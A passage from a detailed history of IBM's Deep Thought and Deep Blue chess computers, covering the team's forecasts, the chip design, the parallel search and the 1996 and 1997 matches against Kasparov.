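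Pierre Nolot, a French commentator, objected that the Deep Thought team did not seem to believe its own rating figure of 3400. He wrote his response for *Pour la Science*, which published the team's *Scientific American* article in French. Alliot (1990), in *Feng's (Deep Thought) article in Scientific American (long)*, translated the response for a chess newsgroup. Nolot calculated that a player rated 3400 would win 23 or 24 games of a 25-game match against Kasparov, and he asked why the team wrote that the machine would threaten the world champion rather than destroy him.

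The usual conversion from rating difference to expected score supports Nolot's arithmetic: even with the 500-point lead given in the article, the machine should score nearly 24 points out of 25. Hsu replied that the figure of 3400 came from "simple minded extrapolation" and that the English version made the team's reservations fairly obvious. The English version does make the rating conditional on the old relation continuing to hold, but without indicating how far short the team thought the machine might fall.

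If a "serious challenge" meant playing at about Kasparov's level, the machine needed to gain roughly 300 points from its four extra plies, or 75 points per ply. That is well under half the rate the builders had observed. The forecast of a challenge could therefore be right even if each extra ply added far fewer points than before, but the forecast of a 3400 rating required the gain per ply not to fall.

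Nolot also objected that strategy matters more than tactics among the best players and that Deep Thought had no strategy. He thought Kasparov had more to fear from the young grandmasters Vassily Ivanchuk and Boris Gelfand. Alliot doubted that anyone could reduce chess to tactics, but he thought a machine might still beat the champion by tactics alone within a few years, because even world championship games contained tactical mistakes and a fast enough machine would exploit every one.

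Alliot also asked how the machine's speed would grow with the number of processors, and whether the messages between them would slow it down. These questions mattered for the schedule because the team was proposing to run a thousand processors within two years, and bugs had just forced it to withdraw a version with six.

### The estimate of 150 million

Hsu and colleagues published a different calculation in their 1995 overview of Deep Blue. They started with the rating difference of roughly 350 points, then argued that Kasparov could very well have been playing effectively another 200 points above the computer because he had studied all its games before the 1989 match. By this calculation, the machine had to make up 550 points.

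At 200 points per ply, that takes 2.75 plies, which they rounded up to three. Three plies require $6^3 = 216$ times the speed. Deep Thought searched about 700,000 positions per second, so a machine on equal terms with Kasparov would need

$$700{,}000 \times 216 \approx 150 \text{ million positions per second}$$

Without the rounding, an increase of exactly 2.75 plies would require only about 97 million positions per second. The allowance for preparation has a larger effect, since 200 points is one full ply. Without it, the same method gives about 16 million.

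The 200 points were an informed guess. The 1989 score cannot confirm them, because a gap of 350 points already made a 2–0 defeat likely. The starting speed is also uncertain. Deep Thought earned its rating mostly with the two-processor version, so 700,000 positions per second is the right figure to combine with the 350-point gap. But the version that lost to Kasparov was supposed to search over two million. If that version, bugs included, was 550 points behind him, three more plies would raise the required speed to more than 430 million positions per second.

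The figure of 150 million is almost a thousand times Belle's speed, a target that Hsu and his fellow students had once discussed and doubted would be enough. The new estimate was also only for an even match, and IBM wanted to win, so the team still aimed for about a billion positions per second in 1995. By the team's own rule, an increase from 700,000 to a billion is worth about 810 points. Subtracting 550 leaves a lead of 260, or an expected score of about 80 percent. That would be a clear victory but not the rout that Nolot had derived from the figure of 3400, so the allowance for preparation partly answers him.

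### Whether the loss changed the date

The defeat does not seem to have moved the team's forecast back. Hsu had said 1994 five months before the match, and a year after it he and three colleagues wrote "perhaps as soon as 1992". The two dates are not quite comparable, because Hsu's answer to the Edmonton survey was the year in which a program would be able to win, while 1992 was the earliest year in which the four colleagues thought one might. Hsu himself may still have considered 1994 more likely. But nothing in the article suggests that losing to Kasparov had made any of them expect a longer wait.

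Others who followed the project were just as confident. In February 1990, Leinecker reported Kasparov's victory in *COMPUTE!* magazine, along with a prediction by Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, that a computer would be world champion within four years. Hyatt later postponed his forecast date, but he announced the change more than three years after the match and attributed it to his own difficulties with evaluation.

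The design target stayed about the same too. Hsu's figures in late 1988 came to 900 million positions per second, and the plans of 1989 and 1990 called for a billion. The team first responded to the defeat by repairing and improving Deep Thought. After the Karpov game, Hsu announced a break of about six months from play to rework all the software. According to the Computer History Museum's *Challenging the World Champion*, the Kasparov match also led the team to refine its software and add more custom processors.

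The reasoning did change, but it is hard to tell when. The 1990 article attributed the argument about preparation to Kasparov and left preparation out of its rating estimate. The 1995 paper counted preparation as 200 points, more than a third of the gap the machine had to close. This calculation comes just before the paper's account of the plan adopted after the 1989 match, so Hsu and his co-authors may have made it well before they published it. If they had made it by October 1990, they could still have expected a billion positions per second to be enough, and the forecast date of victory would have depended on how quickly they could build the machine.

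The 1995 paper gave no year for a victory but expressed the belief that the time was at hand. It said that very famous computer scientists had been known to make over-optimistic predictions about chess, citing Herbert Simon, who in 1957 had predicted a computer world champion before 1967. It said the same of famous chess players, citing Kasparov, but did not mention the builders' own forecast of victory by 1992.

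## Slower progress at IBM, 1989 to 1996

Deep Blue was meant to beat Kasparov in 1992, but it had not yet played a game when Hsu, Campbell and Joseph Hoane published their overview of it in 1995. By then IBM had paid for almost six years of work on the machine.

### What IBM wanted and what it provided

Peter Brown, an IBM employee, was studying for a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon while the students were building Deep Thought. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006), Campbell recalled that Brown told his managers about the machine and that the win over Larsen also got IBM's attention. The company's Watson Research Center in Yorktown Heights, New York, was always looking for good researchers, and Campbell believed it would have wanted the students whatever they worked on. Chess would also serve as a test problem for parallel computing, and a successful machine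 would bring IBM prestige, which its researchers called "luster".

In Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*, Campbell said IBM wanted to know whether the best players had some ability that computers would not match for the foreseeable future. He said the team thought it could beat them within a few years, while other researchers expected it to take decades. Campbell said this long after the event, but his account matches what the team published in 1990.

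IBM's representatives emphasised the research. In Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* (1996), John Horgan's interview with the team three weeks after the first Deep Blue match, the team's manager, Chung-Jen Tan, said the company would stop once it had learned enough about parallel processing from chess. A photo caption, the Computer History Museum's *IBM Deep Blue Team*, lists IBM's image as a technology leader before possible uses in business and science. Hsu later said that the chess chip was useful only for chess. The idea of pairing a general-purpose computer with circuits for its most frequent calculations could carry over, but only to other specialised tasks. Research alone therefore seems a weak reason for supporting a project that earned no revenue for seven years, and recruitment and publicity probably mattered at least as much.

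Hsu, Campbell and Anantharaman moved to IBM in 1989 and 1990, while Nowatzyk went to Sun Microsystems. Hoane, a programmer, replaced Anantharaman in late 1990. By 1996 the team also included Tan and another programmer, Jerry Brody. The Computer History Museum's caption *The core Deep Blue team* lists only Hoane, Hsu and Campbell.

Hoane told Horgan that the team had spent a combined 25 years or so on chess, compared with about 28 for Kasparov. The figure fits the three core members if it includes their student years: nearly 11 for Hsu, nine or ten for Campbell and five for Hoane. IBM paid for about 19 years of core staff time before the first match. Assuming each researcher cost $150,000 to $200,000 a year with overheads (not an IBM figure), that comes to about $3 million to $4 million.

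Chip production and computer time would add to that. Tan said the building had a parallel computer with 128 nodes, or processors, but using it for the match would have been very expensive and would have stopped all other research there. Campbell guessed that a more certain victory would have required "hundreds of millions of dollars", the biggest machines and ten grandmasters working for two years, so his figure is not an estimate of what Deep Blue cost.

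### Deep Thought 2

The team did not feel ready to build the planned machine, so it first built Deep Thought 2, completed in 1991. It used the move generator that Hsu had designed as a student, with larger evaluation circuits and entirely new software. It also had an "extended book", which gave bonuses to opening moves that grandmasters had often played with success, so it could choose sensible moves even in opening positions nobody had prepared.

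Accounts differ on the machine's size and speed. The 1995 overview says the team built 24 processors, but Hsu later recalled starting with 21 working chips left over from his student days. Some failed, and the team did not replace them. Hsu and colleagues give a speed of 3 to 5 million positions per second with 14 processors. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) gives 4 to 7 million for 14 to 24 processors. These figures are compatible. Each processor could examine 500,000 positions per second, so 14 would reach 7 million and 24 would reach 12 million if they lost no time to duplicated work or waiting. If the machine reached 4 million with 14 processors and 7 million with 24, it achieved a little under 60 percent of its maximum in both cases.

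The machine's main weakness was that its circuits lacked some chess knowledge. For example, they could not recognise bishops of opposite colours, where each player has one bishop, one moving on light squares and the other on dark. Neither bishop can challenge the other's squares, so a player who is one or even two pawns ahead in an endgame often cannot win. Without this knowledge, a machine may trade pieces to reach an endgame that it scores as winning but that is actually a draw.

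The team added a software "band-aid" for this and similar gaps. It slowed the machine and caused many errors where the software search passed positions to the circuits, presumably because the two parts could score the same kind of position differently. The team kept it because the knowledge it added was worth more than the lost speed.

The machine's results were mixed. At a trade fair in Hannover in March 1991, it scored 2.5 points in seven games against opponents with an average rating of 2514, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. That is a performance rating of about 2410, though seven games give only a rough estimate. The German grandmaster Wahls, who took part, thought IBM might have sponsored the event hoping to outclass the field, which did not happen. Deep Thought 2 won the North American computer championship in 1991, beat the Danish national team 3–1 in 1993, and won an informal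 match that August against Judit Polgar, the world's top-ranked woman. But at the world computer championship in May 1995, it finished half a point behind the leaders, and the commercial program Fritz won the title after a play-off.

By 1995 the team put Deep Thought 2 close to 2600 on the international scale, about 200 points below Kasparov. The gap had been about 350 points in 1989, so the team had closed about 150 points in six years. Deep Thought 2 was four to seven times as fast as the ordinary Deep Thought, which should have been worth 160 to 220 points at Belle's rate of 77 points per doubling. The team had therefore gained no more than it might have expected from speed alone, despite its new software and added knowledge. At 25 points a year, catching up with Kasparov would have taken until about 2003, and the machine needed the new chip to get there sooner.

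### Where the time went

Hsu had designed the old move generator in six months, but the new chip took over three years. It was a complete chess machine, with its own evaluation function and search control as well as a move generator, and it had over a million transistors, compared with about 36,000 in the old chip. The design grew further because the team had concluded from Deep Thought 2 that it must put the missing long-range chess knowledge into the hardware.

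Hsu designed the chip alone, although Campbell helped test it. To check the design before production, Hsu had to simulate it in software, which he estimated was at least a thousand times slower than the real chip and perhaps a million times slower. After production, the team could change a pattern's weight but could not add a new pattern. If the chip had an omission or a serious fault, they had to make another chip or work around the problem in software, as with Deep Thought 2. Campbell called the process "quite long and painful".

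The chip also got a late start. According to the 1990 article, Hsu was already designing it, but he wrote in his slides, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, that the work was in full swing only from 1992. The team had expected the finished machine to play its first game that year. Building Deep Thought 2 explains part of the delay, but the forecast was too early even without it. Three years of full-time design starting in October 1990 would have ended in late 1993, with assembly and testing still to be done.

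IBM's publicity for Deep Blue got ahead of work on the chip. In December 1992, Palsberg told a chess newsgroup in *IBM Deep Blue* (1992) that IBM would present the world's strongest chess computer, "IBM Deep Blue", in Copenhagen in February. Hsu replied that there was a misunderstanding and described three stages of development: a simulation of the new search software on Deep Thought 2, a prototype called "Baby Deep Blue" with ten of the new processors, and the final Deep Blue with 1,024. He said only the simulation would be ready for Copenhagen.

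Another reader asked when each stage would be playing in public, but Hsu did not answer in that discussion. In his later report, *Deep Blue Prototype Copenhagen matches (games and comments)*, Hsu (1993) called the machine a prototype. News reports kept calling it Deep Blue, which can give the impression that Deep Blue was playing three years earlier than it was. The 1995 overview gave no completion date either. In his known public statements from these years after the 1992 forecast, Hsu described what the team would build but not when it would finish.

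### Eight chips or a thousand

According to the 1995 overview, a much smaller machine, a circuit card with eight of the new chips, could conceivably play at Kasparov's level if the team optimised it properly and Kasparov had not prepared.

The team reasoned from Deep Thought 2, which was about 200 points below Kasparov. Each new chip would be about as fast as that entire machine. Eight chips working together at 80 percent efficiency, the team's figure for a simple full-width search, would be 6.4 times as fast as one, enough to search slightly more than one extra ply and gain about 200 points. In positions that required very long calculations, the efficiency could fall to 50 percent and the gain to about 155 points.

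The team nevertheless planned to use 1,024 chips, because Kasparov would prepare and IBM wanted to win. The final machine was to fill a rack about six feet tall, with its own host processor. According to the overview, an IBM SP2, a parallel supercomputer, could hold up to 512 chess chips, but there was "no plan to do so at the moment."

IBM received the first chess chips in September 1995, found several faults in them, and received a revised version in January 1996. The team put 216 of the revised chips into a 36-node IBM supercomputer. Campbell recalled that it was a relief not to have to design the whole computer. Hsu said it took a little more work to get a supercomputer for the first match than for the second.

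| | Plan of 1990 | Plan of 1995 | Machine of February 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess chips | 1,000 | 1,024 | 216 |
| Positions per second, each chip | At least 3 million | 3 to 5 million | 1.6 to 2 million |
| Share of the chips' combined speed achieved | 30 percent | 30 percent | About 12 to 29 percent |
| Positions per second, whole machine | About 1 billion | About 1 billion | 50 to 100 million |

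The machine was 10 to 20 times slower than planned. It had about a fifth as many chips as planned, each chip was roughly half as fast as expected, and the chips usually worked together less efficiently. At 77 rating points per doubling of speed, the missing speed would have been worth about 250 to 330 points.

Tan told Horgan that the machine had 32 nodes, but Campbell and colleagues later gave the number as 36. Thirty-six is more likely, because 216 chips divide evenly among 36 nodes, with six on each.

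### Assembled two weeks before the match

Kasparov played Deep Blue in Philadelphia in February 1996. Campbell recalled that the final chips arrived three weeks before the match. Price (1998) wrote in *Deep Blue*, a report on a talk by Hsu, that the team first assembled the complete machine a week later. Hsu said this was why IBM had not supplied Kasparov with any of the machine's games. The full machine played only six games under tournament conditions, all against Kasparov.

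A version with 24 chips on a single node had played three short matches against grandmasters as preparation. It beat Ilya Gurevich 1.5–0.5, drew 1–1 with Patrick Wolff and lost 0–2 to Joel Benjamin, scoring 2.5 points out of six. All three were rated well below Kasparov, so a machine at his level should have won comfortably. This counts against the claim about eight chips, although that claim required optimised software, which the team had not had time to produce. The team had very little help from grandmasters before the first match against Kasparov, but after the loss to Benjamin it wanted him as a consultant, and he helped it prepare for the rematch.

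The team had also not had time to use everything on the chip. The evaluation circuits could recognise about 6,400 features, but the team was unsure how to use some of them and gave those no weight in 1996. Programming errors made the machine crash during the match, and the operators had to restart it. Campbell thought it had survived these problems because a program that searches so many positions usually finds a reasonable move even if part of its evaluation is wrong.

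Deep Blue won the first game. Kasparov tried to checkmate it at the end, but Tan said the machine searched every possible move up to 12 plies ahead and some lines much further, and its search showed it could safely ignore the threat. Tan thought a human player would have been scared. One of the organisers told Maclean's (1996) that Kasparov's loss was "quite a shock to his whole physiology". Kasparov won the second game the next day, drew the next two, and won the last two for a final score of 4–2.

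### How Kasparov adapted

Tan said that Kasparov had discovered how strong the machine was and where it was weak, and had then changed his style and strategy. Kasparov called the first loss the best thing that could have happened to him, because his original approach would have failed later in the match. Campbell agreed that the loss had come early enough for Kasparov to recover.

In one of the games, Kasparov considered sacrificing a bishop for a pawn but decided against it because he feared Deep Blue would calculate the consequences better than he could. After the match he visited IBM's laboratory and tried the sacrifice against the machine. According to Hsu, the machine found a great deal that Kasparov had not seen during the game, and Kasparov was glad he had not tried it then. Avoiding positions that depended on calculation made Deep Blue rely more on its evaluation function. Hsu admitted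 in The Independent's *Chess / Deep Blue seizure* that a human grandmaster had the advantage in some kinds of positions.

The rules allowed the team to change the program between games, but the team was cautious because it had too little time to test changes thoroughly. The team also had to answer draw offers, because the machine could not accept them. When Kasparov offered a draw at move 23 of the fifth game, with the match level, the team refused because neither side seemed to have an advantage. Kasparov won the game. Hoane called the refusal the only human error of the match, while Campbell replied that everyone would have called the team brilliant if it had won.

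The machine's score of 2 out of six agrees well with the team's earlier estimate that 150 million positions per second would make an even match against a prepared Kasparov. By that estimate, the machine, which searched 50 to 100 million, should have been 45 to 120 rating points weaker than Kasparov and scored 2.0 to 2.6.

But that estimate included 200 points for Kasparov's preparation, and this time he had no games to study. Without those 200 points, Deep Blue should have scored at least 4. Either Kasparov learned enough during the match to gain a similar advantage, or the hastily finished machine was weaker than its speed suggested. Hsu concluded afterwards that Deep Blue had too little chess knowledge, and the team spent most of the next year on a new evaluation function.

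### The team's explanation in March 1996

In the interview three weeks later, Horgan said that Hsu, Campbell and two former colleagues had predicted in 1990 that their computer would be rated 3,200 by 1992, far above Kasparov's 2,800. He asked why this had not happened yet. "The truth of the matter is, our project did take longer than expected," Tan replied. Campbell said the team had never predicted a rating of 3,200. He said many people had misread a graph in the article, and that the team had carefully qualified the prediction with phrases such as "If present trends continue".

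Campbell was right that the text of the article did not give a rating of 3,200, but it gave an even higher one, 3,400. He was also right that the figure depended on extra speed continuing to add as much strength as before. No machine had yet reached a billion positions per second, so nobody could say whether that part of the forecast was wrong.

The condition did not apply to the schedule, however. Hsu and colleagues had written without qualification that they expected the machine to play its first game in 1992. Campbell therefore defended the rating estimate in his answer but did not explain the missed date, which only Tan acknowledged.

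Tan also presented the size of the machine as a choice. He said the team had aimed to play at around 2,800 and could have used 128 or 512 nodes to be more certain of reaching that level. A score of two out of six against a player rated 2,800 corresponds to a performance of about 2,675, so the machine fell somewhat short of the goal, though six games are too few to be sure. At six chips per node, 128 nodes would also have needed 768 chess chips, and the final version of the chip had only arrived in January. The team had planned a machine with 1,024 chips as recently as 1995, so lack of time probably limited the machine's size as much as cost did.

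Publicity gave IBM good reason to continue. According to EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess*, Deep Blue's win in the first game made the front pages of major American newspapers, and favourable coverage continued even while Kasparov was winning the match. In a conversation published by Google (2019), Kasparov said the Philadelphia match had been a low-level event run by the Association for Computing Machinery, and that IBM as a corporation was not even involved. IBM's researchers and computers had taken part, so he presumably meant that the company did not organise or promote the match. IBM put up $1.1 million in prize money for the rematch, including $700,000 for the winner.

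During the interview, IBM was still negotiating the rematch. Everyone on the team nodded when Horgan asked whether it was only a matter of time before Deep Blue beat Kasparov easily, but nobody named a year. Hsu said that with some luck it could happen next time, even with the same machine.

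## Deep Blue's chip and the 1997 match

Between the two matches Hsu revised the chess chip, and 480 copies of the new version played Kasparov in New York in May 1997. Each chip generated moves, scored positions and searched the last few plies by itself. It measured 1.4 centimetres square, used about one watt and was made with a 0.6-micron process, compared with three microns for Hsu's student chip. According to the Computer History Museum's *Deep Blue custom chess chip, version 2*, it had 1.5 million transistors, a quarter as many as the Pentium II, then the leading microprocessor. The chip ran at 24 megahertz and needed about ten clock cycles per position, which gives about 2.4 million positions per second. Hsu puts the range at 2 to 2.5 million.

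### Inside the chip

The move generator used Belle's two cycles, which find a victim and then an attacker, but it could also generate particular kinds of moves directly, such as checks. To find White's checks, it had all the white pieces send out their attack signals while the black king's square sent out reverse signals of every type. A white piece could give check from any square where the two signals matched.

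In the position used earlier to explain Belle, but without Black's queen, the white rook on d1 sends its signal up the file to d8. The black king on g8 sends a rook signal along the back rank, which also reaches d8. Because both signals reach d8, the chip produces the check there without going through the rook's other moves.

Deep Blue's move generator had one mode that produced checking moves and another that produced escapes from check. Deep Thought's generator could do neither, so its circuits could not easily follow checks beyond the normal search depth. Deep Blue's quiescence search included captures, some checks and the replies to those checks. For 1997, Hsu added a mode that produced moves attacking an enemy piece, which let the chip skip irrelevant moves in the last few plies before quiescence search.

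Hsu divided the evaluation function into a fast part and a slow part because a version that computed everything at once would not fit on one chip. The fast part takes one clock cycle. It adds up the values of the pieces on their squares and recognises a few other features worth many points, such as a passed pawn that the enemy king can no longer catch. The slow part takes 11 cycles, eight to scan the board one file at a time and three for the last results to pass through the circuits. It scores subtler features such as pawn structure, pinned pieces and king safety. Before a king has castled, for example, the chip scores its safety on each wing and in the centre, then combines the three scores according to how easily the king can castle.

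In a search of realistic depth, only about 15 percent of positions need the slow part. Suppose the search has to determine whether a position scores above +0.3 pawns for White, and White has just lost a queen. The fast score is around −9, and good pawn structure cannot make up the difference, so the chip stops after one cycle. Such lopsided positions are common because a full-width search tries many bad moves. For closer cases, the chip uses a running average of recent slow scores as an estimate, since related positions tend to have similar slow scores. It turns the shortcut off in unusual positions, such as endgames where a player with an extra piece still cannot win. If every position needed all 11 cycles, and nothing else could run at the same time, the average would rise from 10 cycles to about 19.

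A regular alpha-beta search keeps two bounds for every ply of the line it is searching, in a memory called a value stack. Hsu's chip used a null-window search, which determines only whether a position is better or worse than one test value. The same value serves at every ply, so the chip needed no stack. This is enough for most moves, because once White has a move worth +0.3, another move matters only if it is worth more. To get an exact score, the host repeats the search with different test values, halving the remaining range each time. A score with 128 possible values takes seven searches, though several chips can share them. Hsu considered the method about as efficient overall as regular alpha-beta.

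The 1996 chip, like ChipTest's engine, could not detect repeated positions. The new chip stored the last 32 plies and counted how many pieces now stood on different squares than in each earlier position. If both players move a knight out and back, the count for the position four plies earlier falls to zero, and the position has repeated. A count of one means that a single move might repeat the position, which could save a losing player. Ordinary programs look for repetitions in a table of earlier positions, which gives no such warning.

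### One search, three levels

The chips worked under an IBM RS/6000 SP, a supercomputer made up of 30 linked workstations, or nodes. Each node controlled 16 chips. One node, the master, also directed the other 29. Hsu describes a 12-ply search in three stages:

| Plies | Where the search runs | Positions reached by the last ply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Master node, in software | About a thousand |
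| 5 to 8 | All 30 nodes, in software | About a million |
| 9 to 12, then quiescence search | 480 chips | A billion or more |

The software controlled two thirds of the search depth but handled less than 1 percent of the positions, so even a slow, complicated search method in the first eight plies reduced the machine's speed only slightly.

If each position leads to six others, a four-ply search ends in about 1,300 positions, and quiescence search raises the total to between 2,600 and 5,200. A chip could finish that in one or two milliseconds, while its node did other work. Positions with many captures and checks could take far longer and leave other chips idle. Campbell and colleagues report that a node therefore stopped any chip that had examined more than 8,000 positions, searched further in software, and gave the chips smaller jobs. The master node was the main bottleneck. To reduce waiting,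 it tried to give each of the other nodes a new job before that node finished its current one.

The software searched forcing lines much further than other lines. The team became convinced that the search should be highly selective after Deep Thought lost a correspondence match to the international master Mike Valvo, who had clearly searched deeper than the machine. Their new method gave a line credit for forcing moves, in steps of a quarter of a ply. A move could earn credit if it was the only good reply, if it was one of two or three good replies, or if it answered a threat of mate. Once the credit passed two plies, the program searched the line further. A credit of 2.5 added one ply, and 3.25 added two. A single forced move therefore had little effect, but several in one line made the search much deeper. White and Black had separate credits because both sides' best moves may be forced,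 and adding the credits together would have made the search grow out of control.

Campbell and colleagues tested the method on a position from the second game of the match, using Deep Blue Jr., a single-node version. In a 12-ply search, the software searched lines to depths of 8 to 23 plies. They estimated that the chips extended the longest lines to 39 plies. Searching forcing lines more deeply reduced the depth everywhere else by about two plies. In three minutes, the full machine searched every move to an average depth of 12.2 plies.

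### 126 million positions per second

People usually quote Deep Blue's speed as 200 million positions per second, the figure IBM gave at the time. Hsu also called it the average in his conference slides. Campbell and colleagues later reported that the machine averaged about 100 million in tactical positions and close to 200 million in quiet ones. They measured an average of 126 million across all the match's searches longer than a minute, and a highest sustained speed of 330 million. At 77 rating points per doubling of speed, the difference between 126 and 200 million amounts to about 50 points.

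Together the chips could in theory examine about a billion positions per second, so most of their capacity went unused. Some of the positions they examined were unnecessary. Campbell and colleagues estimated, from only indirect evidence, that the full machine was about 8 percent efficient in tactical positions and 12 percent efficient in quiet ones. By that estimate, it completed a search 38 to 58 times as fast as one chip, while examining positions about 45 to 90 times as fast. The difference presumably came from positions that a single chip would have pruned.

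Hsu thought that more work on the software could have made the machine two to four times faster, a gain of about 80 to 150 points by the same rule. Between the two matches, the team changed little in the parallel search and spent its time on chess knowledge instead.

### Knowledge before speed

After the first match, Hsu no longer thought speed was enough. For the new chip, he made speed secondary to including as much chess knowledge as possible, with weights the team could change in software. If Kasparov found a weakness in one game, the team could adjust the weights before the next, and it did make changes between games.

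Tan wrote a list of possible improvements in early March 1996, according to the New York Times article *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997). One attempt, which failed completely, was to adapt a program that finds similarities between genetic patterns. The team hoped to match a position with one from a grandmaster's game and apply the same ideas. But a difference on one square can change the best plan, and the team found no useful definition of similar positions.

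Joel Benjamin, the grandmaster who had beaten the small version of Deep Blue before the first match, joined the project full-time in August 1996. He played what he called take-back chess against the machine, retracting moves and trying others until he found a position it misjudged. Hoane changed the program based on Benjamin's observations. In *Deep Blue rediscovered*, Sadler describes how the team also wrote software that displayed the evaluation, which helped Benjamin analyse with Deep Blue Jr.

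One problem Benjamin found was that Deep Blue exchanged pawns to open a file for its rooks as soon as it could. Chess books advise putting a rook on an open file, one without pawns, and programs give a bonus for it. But once the file was open, the opponent could bring a rook to it and exchange rooks, which erased the advantage. A grandmaster might keep the file closed, place the rooks and queen behind the pawn, and open the file when the opponent was least able to respond. Hsu changed the circuits so that a rook received about half the open-file bonus when it stood behind a pawn that might capture an enemy pawn.

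The number of features rose from about 6,400 to over 8,000, but a single chess idea could involve hundreds of them. The chip's evaluation of rooks on files, for example, depended on how central the file was, whether each side had a pawn on it, what blocked it, and how many rooks stood in front of their own pawns. Each combination had its own value, and there were 192 combinations for each colour, making 384 features for rooks on files.

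The team chose most of the weights by hand but also used two automatic tools. The first found features, such as rooks on files, whose weights seemed to make little difference, which suggested that these features were too crude. The second compared the machine's preferences with those of experts. Its results suggested that the weights for the pawns sheltering the king were too low, so the team raised them shortly before the match.

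In preparation games, Deep Blue Jr. beat the grandmasters Larry Christiansen and Michael Rohde, each by 1.5 to 0.5. It also scored more than three quarters of the points against the project's own grandmasters, whose international ratings averaged in the high 2500s. Hsu concluded that even this version, with 24 chips, played above 2700, which would have placed it among the world's top ten. But these were training games, and he does not say how many.

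### The price of fixed circuits

As in Hitech, each new evaluation feature took up circuit space but added almost no time. However, the team could not add features after production, so it had to do without a missing one or imitate it with the features it had.

Faults were also hard to fix. In February 1997, three months before the match, a bug related to the new chip made Deep Blue find queens that were not on the board. The team needed two weeks to correct the bug in software.

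The chip had no transposition table to store positions already searched. The software had one for the upper part of the tree, but the chips searched the last few plies without it. The chip could extend its search after a forced move only at the start of its part of the search, because more general extensions might never have ended without a table.

The chip did little pruning beyond alpha-beta. By 1997 researchers had experimented with null-move pruning, which lets one side pass and abandons the line if that side still has a good enough position. When the team designed the hardware, it did not think the evidence for null-move pruning was strong enough to include it. Campbell and colleagues wrote in 2001 that later research suggested such pruning might have improved the machine significantly.

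Hsu had planned for such omissions. The chip had a connection for external programmable circuits, which could have supplied a transposition table, more pruning and new evaluation features. The team ran out of time and never used the connection.

Dividing the search between software and hardware caused errors. The two parts extended different lines, so a threat found by one could lie beyond the search depth of the other, another form of the horizon effect. As in Hitech, the host set many of the weights only once, before the search began, so some no longer suited positions deep in a line.

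### Six games in New York

Most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points in the rematch. His international rating had reached a record of about 2820, and he had dominated the end of the first match. The computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat describe the rematch games in a report.

| Game | White | Result | Score, Deep Blue–Kasparov |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kasparov | Kasparov won | 0–1 |
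| 2 | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won | 1–1 |
| 3 | Kasparov | Draw | 1.5–1.5 |
| 4 | Deep Blue | Draw | 2–2 |
| 5 | Kasparov | Draw | 2.5–2.5 |
| 6 | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won | 3.5–2.5 |

The first game went as Kasparov had planned. He played quietly, gave up a rook for a minor piece and a pawn, and won with his passed pawns. Hsu later blamed the loss on the new king-safety weights. He told the Computer History Museum that the team had set them so high that the score reached its maximum too early, and the machine could no longer distinguish a very unsafe king from an extremely unsafe one.

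Deep Blue's last move in that game was an obvious mistake. It had been calculating the line that would prolong the game most, then suddenly switched to a different move. The team resigned. Campbell told UALR Public Radio (2014) that a bug had produced a random move. He had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind the move.

In the second game Kasparov chose a closed position, the kind that computers usually played badly. But Deep Blue lined up its pieces on a file that was still closed, as Benjamin had taught the team, and Kasparov had to defend against the file being opened. Later Deep Blue astonished him by moving a bishop to e4 instead of winning material with its queen. Schaeffer and Plaat give the ordinary explanation that the queen move's score fell as the search went deeper, because Kasparov would get good play in return for the material. The machine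 therefore spent about 15 minutes on the move instead of the usual three, and found an alternative without this drawback.

Kasparov resigned that game in a position he could have drawn by checking the white king endlessly. He had missed the draw and learned of it at lunch the next day. After the third game, he suggested that humans might have been choosing the machine's moves, since he could not see how it had found the bishop move yet allowed the draw. Deep Blue did both because its search was deep enough to find the bishop move but slightly too shallow to find the draw.

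The next three games ended in draws. In the third, Kasparov built a strong position but had no serious winning chances after he gave up a pawn. In the fourth he missed at least one win, and in the fifth Deep Blue held the draw by attacking his king while he advanced a pawn. The sixth game lasted 19 moves. Kasparov moved a pawn to h6 on move 7, and Deep Blue gave up a knight for a pawn to expose his king.

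The Independent called the pawn move a known trap and thought Kasparov had forgotten to move his bishop first. Schaeffer and Plaat also considered this likely. Hsu believed the move was a gamble. Computers of the time usually grabbed a second pawn and gave up the attack, which left them without enough in return for the knight. Just before the match, someone had published a win as Black against a computer from the same position. With its higher weights for king safety, Deep Blue valued the attack at about three pawns, so it scored itself a pawn ahead despite the lost material. If Hsu was right, the higher weights helped Deep Blue win the last game, although they had hurt it in the first.

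### How much six games prove

Hsu calculated Deep Blue's performance rating at about 2875, some 60 points above Kasparov's rating, but added that six games were too few to take the figure very seriously. The typical error in a rating based on six games is about 100 points. If two players are equally strong and draw half their games, each has a 39 percent chance of winning a six-game match. A player 100 points weaker than the opponent wins about one such match in ten.

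The games do not settle the question either. A draw in the second game would have made the final score 3–3, and Schaeffer and Plaat thought Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to use his opportunities. But analysts later found that Deep Blue could have drawn the first game. Kasparov also prepared badly, by his own account. He expected a machine much like the commercial programs and chose openings he rarely played, to take it out of its prepared lines. None of the openings that Benjamin's group had prepared specially for him occurred, but the positions were unfamiliar to him too.

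Levy (1997) concluded that Deep Blue was among the world's top four players, with Kasparov, Karpov and Viswanathan Anand. This is a reasonable reading of the result, but the 1997 machine played only Kasparov, so nobody knows how it would have done against Karpov's quieter style.

Deep Blue appears to have improved between the 1996 and 1997 matches. Its score rose from two points to three and a half, a gain equivalent to about 180 rating points. Running about twice as fast would account for some 77 of those, leaving roughly 100 for the new evaluation function and the grandmasters' work. That division is very uncertain because each match had only six games.

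Frederic Friedel, Kasparov's computer adviser, gave the credit to the programming. In the New York Times article, he said the commercial program Fritz found 80 percent of Deep Blue's moves within about a minute, found most of the others after six to eight hours, and missed only about 1 percent. But these times suggest that speed mattered as well as knowledge, because six hours is 120 times the three minutes Deep Blue usually took.

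### Compared with the plan

The machine that beat Kasparov was much smaller and slower than the one Hsu and colleagues had promised in *Scientific American* in 1990.

| | Plan of 1990 | Deep Blue in May 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess chips | 1,000 | 480 |
| Positions per second, each chip | At least 3 million | 2 to 2.5 million |
| Positions per second, whole machine | About 1 billion | 126 million on average |
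| Normal search depth | 14 or 15 plies | 12.2 plies |
| Depth in forcing lines | 30 to 60 plies | Up to about 40 plies |
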